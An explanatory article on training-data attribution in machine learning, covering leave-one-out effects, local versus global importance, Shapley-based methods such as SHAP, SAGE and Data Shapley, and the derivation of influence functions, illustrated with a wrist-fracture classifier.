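# Training-data attribution: explaining one prediction versus explaining accuracy on a dataset

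## What it means to attribute a model's behaviour to its training data

Training-data attribution means scoring each example in a machine-learning model's training set by how much it affected the model's behaviour. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this "influence analysis" and lists "data valuation" and "data attribution" as other names. The behaviour to explain may be a single prediction or performance over a whole dataset, and a training example can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other.

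A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a classifier might take an X-ray of a wrist and return the probability that the bone is broken. Its training set is a collection of X-rays that radiologists have labelled "fracture" or "no fracture", and each labelled X-ray is one training example. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 1.61 when it is 0.2. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The training algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch, usually for several passes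 through the data.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each shift (the learning rate) or the number of examples in a batch. The random seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, and it fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. A training run is one execution of training with particular data, hyperparameters and seed. Engineers evaluate the finished model on a validation set, a collection of examples kept out of training. A query is an input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

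### The leave-one-out effect

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a modern machine learning model's predictions would change if a given training example had been absent. Statisticians had asked the same counterfactual question about linear regression for decades. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics. To show why the question matters for regression, Hammoudeh and Lowd use an example in which most of the points follow the line y = 2x, but one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2 shifts the least-squares line so much that it predicts every training value poorly.

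The literal way to answer the question is to delete the example, train again and compare. Write D for the training set, zᵢ for one training example in it, q for the query, θ(D) for the weights that training on D produces, and L(q; θ) for the loss on the query. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ on q is then

$$\text{LOO}(z_i, q) = L(q;\, \theta(D \setminus z_i)) - L(q;\, \theta(D)),$$

that is, the loss without the example minus the loss with it. Suppose the classifier looks at a wrist that really is broken and gives "fracture" a probability of only 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. An engineer deletes one training X-ray of a similar break, retrains, and the probability falls to 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. The deleted X-ray has an effect of +0.69: it was helping, just not enough. The engineer puts it back and deletes a different X-ray, one that shows a break but carries the label "no fracture". Now the probability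 climbs to 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.69, so the effect is −0.92.

From here on, a positive score means that the training example lowers the loss, and a negative score means that it raises the loss. Researchers often call these examples proponents and opponents, respectively. Papers differ in which sign they use. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when an example gets slightly more weight in training, so their helpful examples have negative scores. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the measurement without the example from the measurement with it, so helpful examples also have negative scores when the measurement is a loss. For a positive score to mean that an example helps, we have to subtract the loss with the example from the loss without it, and reverse the order for accuracy, where higher is better.

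Leave-one-out is the usual reference point, partly because it requires few assumptions. Anyone who can train a model can in principle compute it, whatever the architecture, and a layperson can understand the result. Many faster methods are also designed to approximate it. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients and curvature to estimate it without retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the counterfactual change in test loss as a natural "ground-truth" attribution, with the caveat that computing a loss requires the correct label for the query. Without a label, one has to use a quantity based on the prediction alone.

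Leave-one-out scoring takes a lot of computation. Scoring n training examples by leaving each one out means training n + 1 models, and repeating this with different seeds to account for randomness in training multiplies the number of runs. *LoRIF*, a 2026 paper on faster attribution, reports leave-one-out effects for just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a small language model. This took 2,550 training runs, because each of 50 seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example missing.

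A less obvious problem is that deleting one example at a time can miss examples that matter. If the training set holds two nearly identical X-rays of the same rare break, deleting either one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn from the other, but deleting both could change a lot. In *Instance explanations*, a University of Washington lecture, Covert and Lee (2022) list this as the main drawback of leave-one-out. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a coherent group of examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Leave-one-out is therefore a reference point in the sense that it is exactly defined and widely accepted, but it may not capture everything people mean by an example's importance.

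### Three choices behind every score

Applying leave-one-out to a query's loss already involves several decisions. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups them into three kinds: what behaviour to attribute, what to attribute it to, and how to measure the influence.

Attributing a behaviour to training data requires expressing it as a single number, which a target function computes from the model's weights. The target function is usually the loss on one query, but it can also be, for example, the model's raw output for a class or the loss summed over a test set.

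The training unit is most often a single example, but it can be smaller or larger. For a language model, it can be a token (a word or piece of a word). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) computes scores for the tokens inside a training document. Among units larger than a token, Deng and colleagues list concepts (key phrases or sections of a document), groups of examples and whole domains. For the wrist classifier, a group might be every image from one faulty scanner, and a domain might be everything one hospital supplied.

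A measure of influence specifies a change to the training data and how the model responds to it. One measure is the effect of deleting an example and retraining the model. Another, Data Shapley, averages the gain from adding the example over every order in which the training examples could be added.

These choices would matter less if they all led to roughly the same ranking of examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested whether they do. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, because such a model has a single best set of weights and the experimenters could compute the relevant quantities accurately. Then they varied one choice at a time:

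- For the target function, they held everything else fixed and compared the loss on the query with the logit, the raw class score before its conversion into a probability. The two gave significantly different rankings.
- For the change to the data, they compared deleting an example with giving it extra weight. Those rankings diverged too.
- For the model's response, they compared one further training step on the example with fully re-optimising the model after a tiny reweighting. The resulting scores were nearly uncorrelated.

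With a model this simple there is little approximation error, so the rankings differ because they measure different quantities. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the same lesson from other recent work, that researchers should settle which quantity is the target before arguing about how well a method estimates it. This seems right, but people often skip the first step. Two methods can rank different training examples as most important even when each estimates its own target accurately.

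### One prediction or a whole dataset

Local and global importance differ in the first of those choices, the target function. Local importance is the effect of a training example on the model's output for one query, while global importance is its effect on performance over a whole dataset. Covert and Lee likewise distinguish between a focus on an individual prediction and a focus on dataset accuracy.

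In the wrist example, the local question concerns the one broken wrist that the classifier missed, and the target function is the loss on that X-ray. The global question concerns the classifier's overall error rate, or its mean loss on a validation set of, say, 1,000 X-rays. With the mean loss over queries q₁ to qₘ as the target, the leave-one-out effect becomes

$$\text{LOO}_{\text{global}}(z_i) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{LOO}(z_i, q_j),$$

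which is just the average of the local effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd, who call an effect on many queries together "joint influence", note that most methods add up in this way, though some provably do not. The averaging can make a locally dramatic example almost invisible. Suppose the missed wrist is one of the 1,000 validation X-rays. The mislabelled training X-ray had a local effect of −0.92 on it, and if deleting that training X-ray changes nothing for the other 999, its global effect is −0.00092.

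Unlike the mean loss, the error rate changes only when a prediction goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If removing an example makes the classifier slightly less confident everywhere but changes none of its decisions, that example has a global effect on the loss and no effect on the error rate.

"Local" has other meanings in this literature. *Integrated Influence* (2025) calls leave-one-out a local method, in contrast to following a path from an uninformative baseline to the current training set. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses the word to mean restricting the calculation to the training examples relevant to a given test prediction.

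### One trained model or the average over training runs

People often confuse the local/global distinction with a second one, between a single trained model and the procedure that trained it. Suppose the hospital trains its classifier twice on identical data with different seeds. The initial weights and the order of the X-rays differ, so the two runs produce different models, and one may miss the broken wrist while the other catches it. A question about "the effect of this training X-ray" could then be about the classifier now in use, or about what the training procedure tends to produce.

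*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes what would happen if someone trained a new model without a given example from what effect the example had on one specific model. It calls the second question single-model attribution. The first concerns the example's average effect across training runs, which is also useful to know. For instance, Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an attacker who plants malicious examples in a training set without knowing the random seed, and who therefore needs examples that do damage across most possible runs.

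Much of the confusion arises because "local" and "global" can describe both distinctions. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) separates explanations that are local or global "in the input sense" (one query or general behaviour) from those that are local or global "in the model sense" (one trained model or the learning algorithm). Combining the two distinctions gives four questions.

| | One particular trained model | The learning algorithm, on average over runs |
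|---|---|---|
| **One query (local importance)** | How did this training X-ray affect the deployed classifier's reading of this patient's wrist? | If the hospital retrained many times without this training X-ray, how would the average loss on this patient's wrist change? |
| **A whole dataset (global importance)** | How much did this training X-ray raise or lower the deployed classifier's error rate? | How much does this training X-ray add, on average, to the accuracy of classifiers trained this way? |

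Methods exist for all four combinations. Yolcu and colleagues classify data valuation as global in both senses and their own method, which explains single predictions of an already trained model, as local in both. They also describe methods that train on many different subsets of the data and measure the output on one query, which makes them local about the input and global about the model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, supply the remaining combination, which is global about the input and local about the model. They object that valuations based on retraining measure only an average contribution to the learning algorithm, so they track each example's contribution during a single run and add up the scores over all the validation examples.

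Which column an investigator can use depends partly on what they have access to. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes investigators who can rerun the training algorithm, those who have checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and those who have only the final weights, as with a model downloaded from a public site. Investigators with only the final weights can't rerun training with an example left out. Wei and colleagues therefore ask how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which they measure by training it a little further with and without the example and comparing the results. This is still a question about one particular model, but it differs subtly from asking how that model would have turned out if the example had never been in the training data.

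### Who asks which question

The local question mostly matters to people who are dealing with a specific output. A radiologist wants to know why the classifier missed a fracture, and an engineer wants to find and fix the training examples that led to the mistake. Koh and Liang present explanation and debugging as central uses of their method. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) adds auditing and legal compliance, which might require a separate attribution for each query to a deployed model.

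People ask the global question when deciding which examples to clean, which to keep for the next round of training, and what to pay for them. Covert and Lee mention compensating users for their data and setting prices in data markets. Once money depends on the scores, people have a reason to manipulate them, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) says the literature rarely considers participants who do so while still supplying useful data.

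Pricing data can require either a local or a global score. Wang and colleagues found that a training text contributes to a model's performance even on a complete rewrite of that text on the same topic, and they argue that some data owners should receive a share of royalties for generated content. Setting a royalty on one article requires a local score computed for the model that generated it. A company deciding whether to buy ten thousand more X-rays for a classifier it has not yet trained needs a global score, averaged over training runs.

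## The parallel with feature importance

Most methods for explaining a model's behaviour score the features of its input instead of its training examples. A feature is one of the quantities that make up an input, such as a pixel in an image or a patient's age in a medical record. The two tasks are similar if we picture the data as a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Covert and Lee explain in their lecture that feature importance measures the effect of holding out columns, while instance importance, their term for the importance of training examples, measures the effect of holding out rows.

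X-rays are awkward to put in a table because each column would be a single pixel position. Suppose the hospital has a second, simpler model that predicts whether a wrist is broken from three numbers recorded by a nurse. One is the degree of swelling, and the other two are the patient's grip strength, which the grip meter prints in both kilograms and pounds. The table has a column for each number and, say, 10,000 rows, one for each past patient.

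### Three choices, for columns and for rows

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing feature-importance methods all work by removing features, and that three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's effect. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues mixed them to build more than 60 new methods in their experiments. In Deng and colleagues' scheme for data attribution, the choice of how to measure influence covers both removal and summary.

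Removing a column is harder than removing a row because a trained model needs a value for every feature. The nurse's model, for example, can't produce a prediction from two of its three inputs. We can replace the missing value with zero or another default, or borrow values from other patients, either chosen at random or matched to this patient on the remaining features, and average the predictions. We can also train a new model without the column. To remove a row, we just delete it and train again. Covert and Lee mention substitutes that take less computation, such as retraining only the last layer of a neural network or updating the trained model to reflect the deletion. The update can be exact for random forests but only approximate for deep networks.

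An attribution method can explain a model's prediction for one patient, its loss on that patient, or its mean loss over a dataset. The first two give local importance and the third gives global importance, whether the method scores features (the columns of the data) or training examples (the rows).

The simplest summary method is to remove one item at a time. This is called leave-one-out when the items are rows, and feature ablation when they are columns and the model is retrained each time. Other methods start from nothing and add a single item, or search for a small set of features that can support the prediction without the rest. The most popular summary in Covert and colleagues' survey is the Shapley value, which considers every possible subset.

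### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint profit among its members. Take a set N of n items and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the items. The Shapley value of item i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the change in v when i is added to the subset S. The weights make the sum equal to the average of this change over every possible order of adding the items one at a time.

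In the nurse's table, let v be the reduction in mean loss that a set of columns brings. Suppose that swelling always adds 0.2 to v, and that grip strength adds 0.4 whether it is recorded in kilograms, pounds or both. All three columns together then reduce mean loss by 0.6. Swelling has a Shapley value of 0.2. The kilogram column adds 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before the pound column and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is also 0.2, as is the pound column's. Removing one column at a time would give swelling 0.2 and each grip column zero, even though grip strength accounts for two thirds of the total reduction.

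Shapley derived the rule in 1953 from a set of axioms that no other rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value of all the items minus the value of none.
- Symmetry: two items that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: an item that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each item's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

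Without efficiency, the other three properties do not determine the scores, even up to a constant factor. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, omit efficiency and claim that they do. They reject leave-one-out for failing to meet their conditions, but it meets all three. An example that never changes performance gets a score of zero, two interchangeable examples get the same score, and the score for a sum of performance measures is the sum of the scores for each measure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues note that removing single features satisfies the same three axioms, and they identify efficiency as the property that makes the Shapley value unique.

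The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out only if the scores should add up to the total. They should if a hospital is dividing a payment among the patients who supplied the data. It is less clear why an engineer looking for wrong labels would need this, and *2D-Shapley* (Liu, Just and colleagues, 2023) mentions work in which relaxing the axioms made bad data easier to identify. Duplicate columns are a separate problem for leave-one-out, and the Shapley value isn't the only way to solve it. The Banzhaf value, which averages an item's contribution over all subsets with equal weight, also gives both grip columns credit, even though it does not satisfy efficiency.

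The same formula gives three well-known methods, depending on the items and the value function. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 to explain single predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) to explain a model's performance over a dataset. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes Data Shapley as a game in which the players are training examples and the payoff is how well the trained model fits the test data.

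| Method | Items | Value of a subset S | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Features | The model's prediction for one input, given only the features in S | One prediction |
| SAGE | Features | How far the features in S reduce the mean loss, compared with always giving the average prediction | Performance on a dataset |
| Data Shapley | Training examples | Performance on a test set after training on S | Performance on a dataset |

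A high Shapley value does not by itself mean that an item is worth keeping. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who found that the axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features. In the nurse's table, for example, all three columns score 0.2, but if the hospital can keep only two, swelling plus one grip column is worth 0.6, while the two grip columns together are worth 0.4. The same argument applies to choosing which training examples to keep.

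### From local scores to global ones

A SAGE value is an average of local scores, provided that the local scores use the loss. For one patient with features x and label y, define

$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y),$$

where ℓ is the loss, f_S is the model's prediction given only the features in S, and f_∅ is the average prediction. This is how much the features in S reduce the loss on that patient. SAGE's value function is the mean of this quantity over all patients, and because Shapley values are linear,

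$$\phi_i(v_{\text{SAGE}}) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\phi_i(v_{X,Y})\big].$$

Covert and colleagues derive this relationship in the SAGE paper but advise against using it to compute the global score. Explaining every patient separately and then averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their algorithm, which estimates the global score directly by sampling subsets.

Ordinary SHAP values explain the prediction and don't depend on the label. Averaging them with their signs isn't useful. If the fill-in values come from matched patients, as in SHAP's original definition, every feature's average over the data is exactly zero, because the mean prediction is the same whichever features are known. People therefore average the absolute values, but the result measures something different from SAGE.

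Suppose a model's only input is the last digit of the patient's record number. From a chance pattern, it has learned to predict a broken wrist with probability 0.7 when the digit is odd and 0.3 when it is even. The odd and even groups are the same size, and half of the patients in each actually have a broken wrist. The average prediction is 0.5, so the digit's SHAP value is +0.2 or −0.2, and its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.2. Without the digit, the loss is 0.693 for every patient. With it, the loss is 0.357 for half of the patients and 1.204 for the others, an average of 0.780. The digit's SAGE value is therefore −0.087, because it makes the model worse even though it changes every prediction. This fits the SAGE paper's comparison of methods, in which Covert and colleagues mark mean absolute SHAP as unrelated to performance gains.

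The same averaging works for training examples. Ghorbani and Zou treat the negative loss on each test example as a separate value function, so a training example's value for the whole test set is the sum of its values for the individual test examples. Taking absolute values before summing would again measure how far an example moves predictions, regardless of whether it improves them, and a mislabelled X-ray could rank near the top because it makes predictions so much worse.

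However, going straight to the global score saves little computation when the attribution is to training examples instead of features. Retraining takes most of the computation, and once a model has been retrained, computing its loss on each test example separately takes little more than computing the mean.

### Where the parallel fails

SHAP and SAGE values describe a fixed model, and they depend on the rule for filling in missing features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues tested how much this rule matters, using a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Empty pixels have a value of zero, so replacing them with zero changes nothing and they always score zero, even though the empty space at the top of a 4 is what distinguishes it from a 9.

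They then removed pixels from 100 digits, starting with the ones that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the loss rose. The method that did best was the one that handled removed pixels the same way as the test. When the test replaced them with zeros, Shapley values computed with zeros scored highest, at 10.3, while Shapley values computed with a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the first when pixels are missing, scored 4.4. When the test used the surrogate instead, the surrogate-based values scored 3.2 and the zero-based ones 0.5.

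The rule also determines how two correlated features share the credit. Suppose the nurse's model uses only the kilogram column and ignores the pound column. As formally defined, SAGE fills gaps with values from patients who match on the known features. The two columns then get equal credit, since either one reveals the other. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes SAGE because it can give importance to features the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues grant that this may confuse users, but they consider it useful for detecting bias, since a model may rely on a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

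Filling gaps with values from randomly chosen patients would give the pound column a score of zero. But for a model that uses both columns, it requires predictions for impossible patients, such as one with a grip of 40 kilograms and 44 pounds. SAGE's practical algorithm uses random patients anyway because matching is difficult, and the SAGE paper acknowledges that the scores then reflect the model's mechanism more than the information in each feature. The better method depends on whether the question is about the model or the data.

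Deleting a row from the training data requires no filler, because a training algorithm accepts any number of examples, but training without that row produces a different model. Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM are therefore closer counterparts to Data Shapley than SAGE is. In principle, they use a separate model for every subset of features, and they also summarise the loss over a dataset with Shapley values. Like Data Shapley, they measure how well a training procedure can perform with the data it is given, whereas SAGE measures how one particular model uses the data.

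When a model's behaviour affects the data it later learns from, even deleting a row can involve a further choice. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that an investigator must decide whether to keep the later data as recorded or collect them again with the altered model. This choice is independent of which unit to remove and which target to measure.

Duplicate rows cause much the same problem as correlated columns, and the SAGE paper shows how poorly removing one feature at a time can work. For each of five datasets, Covert and colleagues drew several thousand subsets of features, retrained a model on each, and correlated the model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. On MNIST, the correlation was −0.45 for feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, and 0.49 for SAGE. On a dataset of gene activity in breast tumours, the figures were −0.04 and 0.86.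 However, scores from models trained on a single feature did about as well as SAGE on both datasets (0.49 and 0.87), so the experiment is stronger evidence against removing one feature at a time than for Shapley values.

Duplicate examples are only partly like correlated columns. If one column fully determines another and the filler values come from matched patients, adding the second column after the first changes nothing. But a second copy of an X-ray doubles that example's weight in the training loss, so it can change the model even though it contains no new information.

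A bigger difference is the number of items to score. The nurse's three columns have 8 subsets, whereas 100 rows have about 10³⁰, and each subset of rows requires its own training run. Covert and Lee describe the exact calculation as intractable even for 100 rows. Efficiency also makes the average score smaller as the number of items grows. If the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the average score is about 13 percentage points when three columns share the gain, and 0.004 points when 10,000 rows share it. A single changed prediction in a validation set of 1,000 patients moves accuracy by 0.1 points, 25 times the average row's score, and retraining with a different seed could cause that change.

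SAGE's estimates are also random, because its algorithm samples subsets and filler values. But the model stays fixed, and the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. When the items are training examples, v(S) is itself random because it depends on the training seed.

A row's score also depends on which other rows are in the table. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) therefore treats the training set as a random draw from a population and averages an example's Data Shapley value over possible training sets of the same size. This has no obvious equivalent for columns, because the hospital chose to record swelling and grip strength, and few people would regard them as a random sample of all possible measurements.

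### Putting rows and columns together

Liu and colleagues consider data owners who each hold only some of the rows and some of the columns. In their example, a bank and an online retailer in each of two regions want to train a credit model together. The banks and retailers hold different features, and firms in different regions have different customers, so each of the four firms supplies one block of the table.

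Removing a block leaves a hole, which brings back the fill-in problem. Liu and colleagues avoid it by training only on complete rectangles. Let h(S, F) be the performance of a model trained on rows S and columns F. Write S′ for the rows S with row group i added, and F′ for the columns F with column group j added. The contribution of the block where i meets j is

$$\big[h(S', F') - h(S, F')\big] - \big[h(S', F) - h(S, F)\big],$$

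that is, the gain from the new rows when the new columns are present, minus the gain from the new rows when they are absent.

Suppose accuracy is 70% without the extra customers or features, 72% with only the extra customers, 75% with only the extra features and 80% with both. The block then contributes (80 − 75) − (72 − 70) = 3 points, which is how much the gain from adding both exceeds the sum of their separate gains.

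Their method, 2D-Shapley, averages these contributions much as the ordinary Shapley value does, but it needs a weaker symmetry axiom. Reordering the rows or columns should not change a block's value, but swapping individual blocks may, because one might contain temperatures and the other humidity readings. With blocks as small as a single cell, the scores can show whether a training example has a low value because of one very bad entry or several mediocre ones. *2D-OOB* (2024) computes cell scores with less computation by training many models on random samples of the data and testing each one on the examples left out of its sample.

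*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader proposal for a unified view of feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, which scores internal parts of a network such as neurons or layers. It argues that the three differ mainly in what they score, and that they all use the same techniques of perturbing something and measuring the result, using gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. For example, Shapley values are the basis of SHAP for features, Data Shapley for training examples and Neuron Shapley for components.

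Zhang and colleagues hope that this view will help researchers transfer methods between the fields. For instance, researchers have applied many game-theory rules other than the Shapley value only to features. Zhang and colleagues' table lists only one such method for training examples, based on the Banzhaf value, and none for components. They also argue that methods in all three fields need a lot of computation and give scores that vary between random seeds, so a solution in one field may help the others.

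Feature and data attribution share techniques, but this can hide differences in what their scores mean. Integrated Gradients, a feature method, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. TracIn, a data method, follows the path that the weights take during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such paths differ, and that feature attribution leaves the model's parameters unchanged while data attribution goes back to training. The two kinds of method also lack a common theory. Eight feature methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler function, but it is only a hypothesis that something similar unites the data methods. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition covers scores for the output on a given test input, which leaves out global importance, although their table of methods includes Data Shapley.

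They discuss the opposing view that the three fields have benefited from developing separately and will continue to. One argument for it is that each field has its own natural comparisons. Researchers can compare data attribution with coresets, for example, which are small subsets chosen to stand in for a full dataset. For a hospital deciding which X-rays to keep, that comparison is probably more useful than one with SHAP.

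## Scoring training examples for a single prediction

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate every training example's leave-one-out effect on a query. The formula comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training on examples z₁ to zₙ finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the mean loss,

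$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i; \theta).$$

An example is either in the training set or out of it, so there is nothing to differentiate. The way around this is to vary the example's weight in the loss smoothly. Give one example z an extra weight ε, and let the new optimum be

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z; \theta).$$

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the mean loss, which has the same effect as deleting z. If we know how fast the optimum changes with ε at zero, we can extrapolate to estimate the optimum at ε = −1/n.

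The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z; \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z; \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z; \hat\theta).$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It records how sharply the mean loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate

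$$\frac{dL(q; \hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(q; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z; \hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated effect of deletion:

$$\text{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(q; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z; \hat\theta).$$

The two minus signs cancel, so a positive score still means the example helps. To explain something other than the loss, such as the raw score for "fracture", we replace the query gradient with the gradient of that quantity and leave the rest unchanged.

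We can check the formula by hand on a model with one weight. Suppose a hospital predicts the same healing time, θ weeks, for every patient, with loss ½(θ − y)² for a patient who took y weeks. Ten training patients took 6 weeks on average, so θ̂ = 6, and one of them took 15. For a query patient who took 4 weeks, the gradient is 6 − 4 = 2. The 15-week patient's gradient is 6 − 15 = −9, and H is 1, so the score is (2 × 1 × −9)/10 = −1.8. Deleting that patient lowers the average to 5 and the query's loss from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size. It is not exact because removing a tenth of the data is a large step for a straight-line approximation. With 10,000 patients, the step would be far smaller.

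### What each factor contributes

At the optimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so their effects on the weights cancel out. Removing an example z removes its gradient from that sum. In logistic regression, z's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so odd or mislabelled examples have the largest gradients.

One drawback, which Deng and colleagues cite from Hammoudeh and Lowd, is that the formula ranks training examples as uninfluential when the model predicts them confidently. For example, a network that has memorised its only X-ray of a rare break fits that X-ray almost perfectly, so the gradient for it is close to zero. The formula then ranks the X-ray as uninfluential, even if the network could never have recognised such a break without it.

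The inverse Hessian converts a training example's pull on the weights into a movement of the weights. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If thousands of X-rays hold a combination of weights in place, the loss curves steeply in that direction and removing one example hardly moves the weights, but if only a few do, the same pull moves them much further.

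Koh and Liang showed how much the inverse Hessian matters using a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Without it, every training image with the query's label looked helpful and every other image looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many images with the query's label turned out to be harmful.

The query gradient then determines whether the movement affects this prediction. It is the only factor that involves the query, so the same training X-ray can have a large score for one patient's prediction and a score near zero for another's.

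### The 2017 comparison with retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of R and that the loss has second derivatives. It also assumes that R is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and curves upward in every direction, so that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 MNIST digits and picked a digit that it misclassified. They then took the 500 training examples with the largest predicted effects on the loss for that digit and retrained the model without each one, leaving out one example at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

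They also tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network commonly used for images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite. They made the matrix invertible by damping it, which means adding a constant to its diagonal. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

That number is encouraging, but the test was easy. The network had only 2,616 weights, and Koh and Liang retrained it without the example by running 30,000 more steps from the trained weights, rather than starting from scratch.

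Scores can also be inaccurate when the loss lacks a second derivative at some points. They were badly exaggerated for a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink. The second derivative is zero on either side of the kink, so it gives no information about how close an example is to the kink. When Koh and Liang computed the scores with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.95.

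"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also used these derivatives to edit training images instead of deleting them. The classifier, which told dogs from fish, was a large pretrained network with only its last layer trained on 1,800 images. For each of the 591 test images it classified correctly, the researchers tried to flip the prediction by making an invisible change to one training image and retraining. They succeeded for 335 (57%). The scores therefore appear to capture some of the causal effect of training images on predictions, at least when only one layer is trained and the training problem is close to convex.

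### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Later results for neural networks were worse. Basu and colleagues reported that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining and called them fragile. In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated the cause of this mismatch in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

Some of it is ordinary error. The formula extrapolates along a straight line, and with millions of weights people can only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian. But Bae and colleagues found that most of the mismatch came from three differences in the question:

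- Leave-one-out retraining starts from the initial weights, while the influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones. A neural network has many minima, so the two can end up in different places.
- Damping penalises any movement away from the trained weights. Retraining has no such penalty.
- Engineers usually stop training before the minimum. Continuing without z then changes the model partly because z is gone and partly because the model has trained for longer.

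They then wrote down a problem that the practical formula does answer, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained weights, converged or not, and f(θ, xᵢ) the model's output on training input xᵢ. The PBRF is

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \varepsilon L(z; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 .$$

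The middle term pushes the loss on z up, and setting ε to 1/n corresponds to deletion. The last term keeps the weights near θˢ, with λ as the damping constant. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training set near their current values. It measures the gap with a Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s),$$

where Lᵢ(y) is the loss on example i when the model outputs y. This is how far the loss at the new output y lies above a straight line drawn from the old output yˢ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as the common losses are. For squared error and cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss used for the wrist classifier), it is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the model's own current predictions. So θˢ is the best solution at ε = 0 by construction, however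 early training stopped.

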